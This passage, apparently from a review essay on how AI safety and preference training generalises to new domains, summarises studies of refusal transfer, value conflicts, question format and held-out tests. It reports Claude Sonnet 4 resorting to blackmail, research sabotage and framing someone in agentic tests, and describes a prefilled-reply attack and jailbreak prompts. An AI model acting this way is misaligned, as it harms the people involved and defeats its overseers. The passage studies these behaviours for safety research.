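- **Helpful answers.** The models trained on questions from a Reddit forum for engineers and the test used questions from one for cooks.
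- **Safety.** The models trained on requests about cybercrime and the test used requests about violence and physical harm.

The methods included imitation, DPO, PPO and GRPO, as well as KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one stage. The table shows some of Llama's results on summaries. The win rate is how often the judge model, GPT-5-nano, preferred Llama's summary to a human-written reference.

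| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but DPO did much better than GRPO on Reddit posts. DPO's win rate was therefore almost 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, compared with four points lower for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, perhaps because the news references were harder to beat. Compared with imitation alone, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of its improvement carried over.

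Low safety scores on violence may partly reflect how little the models learned about refusing cybercrime requests, rather than a failure to transfer. Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained to imitate responses to cybercrime requests responded safely to only about 40% of requests about violence, and conclude that refusal didn't transfer. But after GRPO on cybercrime preferences, Llama responded safely to only 43.9% of cybercrime requests, up from 38.4% before any training, so there was little learning to transfer. When KTO made OLMo much safer on cybercrime (from 35.9% to 74.5%), its score on violence also rose, from 48.2% to 76.5%.

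The best results came from generating preference data for the new domain. A larger Llama model wrote summaries of the news articles, and Karouzos and colleagues labelled each one as better than the human-written original. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5%. As a control, they trained on the same large model's summaries of Reddit posts, which gave 62.9% on news. Since the same model wrote both sets, most of the 16-point difference probably comes from the subject of the prompts. The number of prompts mattered less, as training on only a tenth of the generated news data still gave a win rate of 77.1%.

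Nobody asked people to compare the summaries, so it is less certain that they would prefer the new ones. About 10% of the new summaries followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones. The larger Llama model used the pattern about as often, so the smaller one had probably copied it. The judge's win rates showed no sign of a problem.

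Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people on the two question-answering forums, with 60 pairs of responses and three people for each. Excluding ties, individual people agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of pairs. They agreed with one another on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs.

Some of this agreement could be chance, although the judge seems about as reliable as another person, judging by these figures. If a person and a judge each favour the trained model's answers 85% of the time, they will agree on about 75% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. For the person who agreed with the judge on 80% of cooking pairs, Cohen's kappa was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. With 60 pairs, the margin of error is also at least ten percentage points.

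A judge may also miss what matters in a new domain. On the cooking forum, a model trained on engineering answers explained roasting vegetables under a turkey as a matter of managing fat and smoke. The standard judge scored the models about the same on both forums. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to favour the manner of a professional cook and penalise engineering jargon. The win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the one trained on generated cooking data rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Because these instructions told the judge what to prefer, it would still be useful to ask people who cook which answers they prefer.

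The study shows that performance can be much lower in a new domain even after ordinary training, though it used no prompts chosen because a model failed on them. A drop after adversarial training therefore need not be due to the attacks. Experiments on adversarial prompts need a control model trained on ordinary prompts and tested in both the old and new domains.

### Generated conflicts between values

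Models that behave well in one situation often behave well in others. Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty under pressure and accepting correction. The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, and they suggest that training on one behaviour might improve others. However, the models came from different developers. A developer that puts more work into safety may train its models on all of these behaviours, which would produce the same correlation even if training on one had no effect on the rest.

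Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested the effect directly by training models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. For 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four base models, once with DPO on 4,000 preference pairs and once by imitation on 5,000 generated examples. They then measured how much each copy had changed on all 66 values.

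The tests were generated scenarios in which two values favour different actions. In one, a user who has no time for research wants a definite yes or no on whether to prune some roses before a frost. A clear answer is what the user wants, but the right one may depend on local conditions. A language model scored how well each response followed each value. If the average score for a value was $a$ before training and $a'$ after, the effect of training was

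$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, it covers a quarter of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so $G$ is 0.25. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, it loses a quarter of its original value, so $G$ is −0.25.

For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. Effects on other values averaged 0.18 in absolute size, but the worst was −0.79, so training on one value can badly weaken another.

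Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one value would affect the other. The rank correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.45 when they measured similarity by the model's internal activity while it applied each value. This is a problem for anyone choosing held-out scenarios, because how similar two situations sound may not show how closely they are linked in the model.

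The way a model learned a value affected these results more than the choice of model did. The pattern of effects after DPO was very similar across the four models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Within a single model, the correlation between the effects of DPO and those of imitation was only 0.60 to 0.69. The two methods used different prompts and responses, so it isn't clear whether the method, the prompts or the responses caused the difference.

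The test scenarios somewhat resemble adversarial prompts. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues chose the model that generated them partly because other models often disagreed about what to do in its scenarios. But a scenario that divides models doesn't necessarily expose a mistake. People might be just as divided about the roses, and the study didn't ask them. The study used the conflicts only as tests, so it can't show whether training on them would help. They could be a good source of training prompts if people first judged which action was right, or whether both were acceptable.

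Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on sets of six values. One of their tests was an attack that no model had trained on. They inserted a reply that violated one of the model's six values into the conversation, as though the model had already written it, and a user then asked for more. Models resisted the attack better when their internal representations of the six values were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43.

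### How the format of the question changes the answer

A new scenario may differ from the training prompts in format as well as subject. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about 1,079 generated moral dilemmas. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each of six moral concerns from a psychological theory. Sometimes the models had to accept or reject a single action, and sometimes they had to choose among two, three or all six.

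In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw that could expose customers' personal data. Warning customers and helping them protect themselves represents care, while stopping all other projects and cleaning up the software represents sanctity, which means preserving purity. The table shows GPT-4o's choices across all the dilemmas.

| Concern | Accepted when offered alone | Chosen from all six |
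|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

The lower percentages in the last column can be consistent with the higher ones, because a manager who approves of all six actions still has to pick one. A model with no preference would choose each about 17% of the time. The change in order is more informative, since GPT-4o accepted the sanctity action more often than the fairness action when it saw each alone, but chose fairness almost five times as often as sanctity when it saw all six.

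Even this could be consistent, if the fairness action was the best option in some dilemmas and unacceptable in others. But it shows that the same model's values can look very different on a yes-or-no test and a multiple-choice test. DiSorbo and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, so their fine-tuned models might agree less with people when choosing among several ways of handling a damaged shirt, such as a refund, a replacement or a discount.

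These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Jotautaitė and colleagues also didn't train any models or ask people the same questions, and people's answers may depend on the format too. A fair test of adversarial training would therefore give people and models each held-out case in more than one format. Otherwise, a model could seem to share people's judgement when it has only learned to answer one type of question.

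### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared training on cases that closely resembled a test the model had failed with training on very different cases. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4 pursued a goal on its own in a fictional organisation and came across an unethical way to achieve it. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

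The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. To improve the responses, they then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its reasoning and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The resulting responses more often explained why the unethical action was wrong.

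Another experiment used a much smaller dataset in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote the responses under extra instructions that encouraged answers in line with its constitution, then reviewed and rewrote them with the relevant section in view. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
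|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, improved responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar situations, improved responses | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

On this test, the advice data matched the results of 28 times as much data about similar situations. It also did better on a separate automated audit that looked for a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two methods worked equally well.

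Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations similar to the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

The result is a reason for caution about training on narrow adversarial prompts, though the prompts may not be its main cause. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote the advice responses, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. When they left out the step that improved the prompts, it rose only to 2%, a difference that could be chance. The responses to the similar situations never went through the same rewriting. The advice data may have carried over better because its responses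 gave better reasons, and similar situations with equally good responses might have carried over well too.

The similar situations were only loosely adversarial. They targeted a known weakness, but the researchers didn't pick out prompts that the model had failed on or reward the generator for causing failures. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, so it would probably have handled most of the training prompts correctly too. A generator that kept searching for new failures might have covered a wider range of situations, or it might have produced more variations on the same few.

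All of these results come from automated tests. Such tests are a reasonable way to detect blackmail, which nearly everyone would condemn. They are less useful for judging whether the model's advice on hard dilemmas matches what people think, because the responses followed Anthropic's constitution and nobody compared them with a range of human opinions.

In one further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues did train on attacks. They started with Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning prompts for safety, which mostly contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, with few or no background instructions. They kept the users' messages the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, even though the training prompts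 were still ordinary conversations with a user. Both versions used the same attacks, so the faster improvement came from the more varied instructions and tool descriptions.
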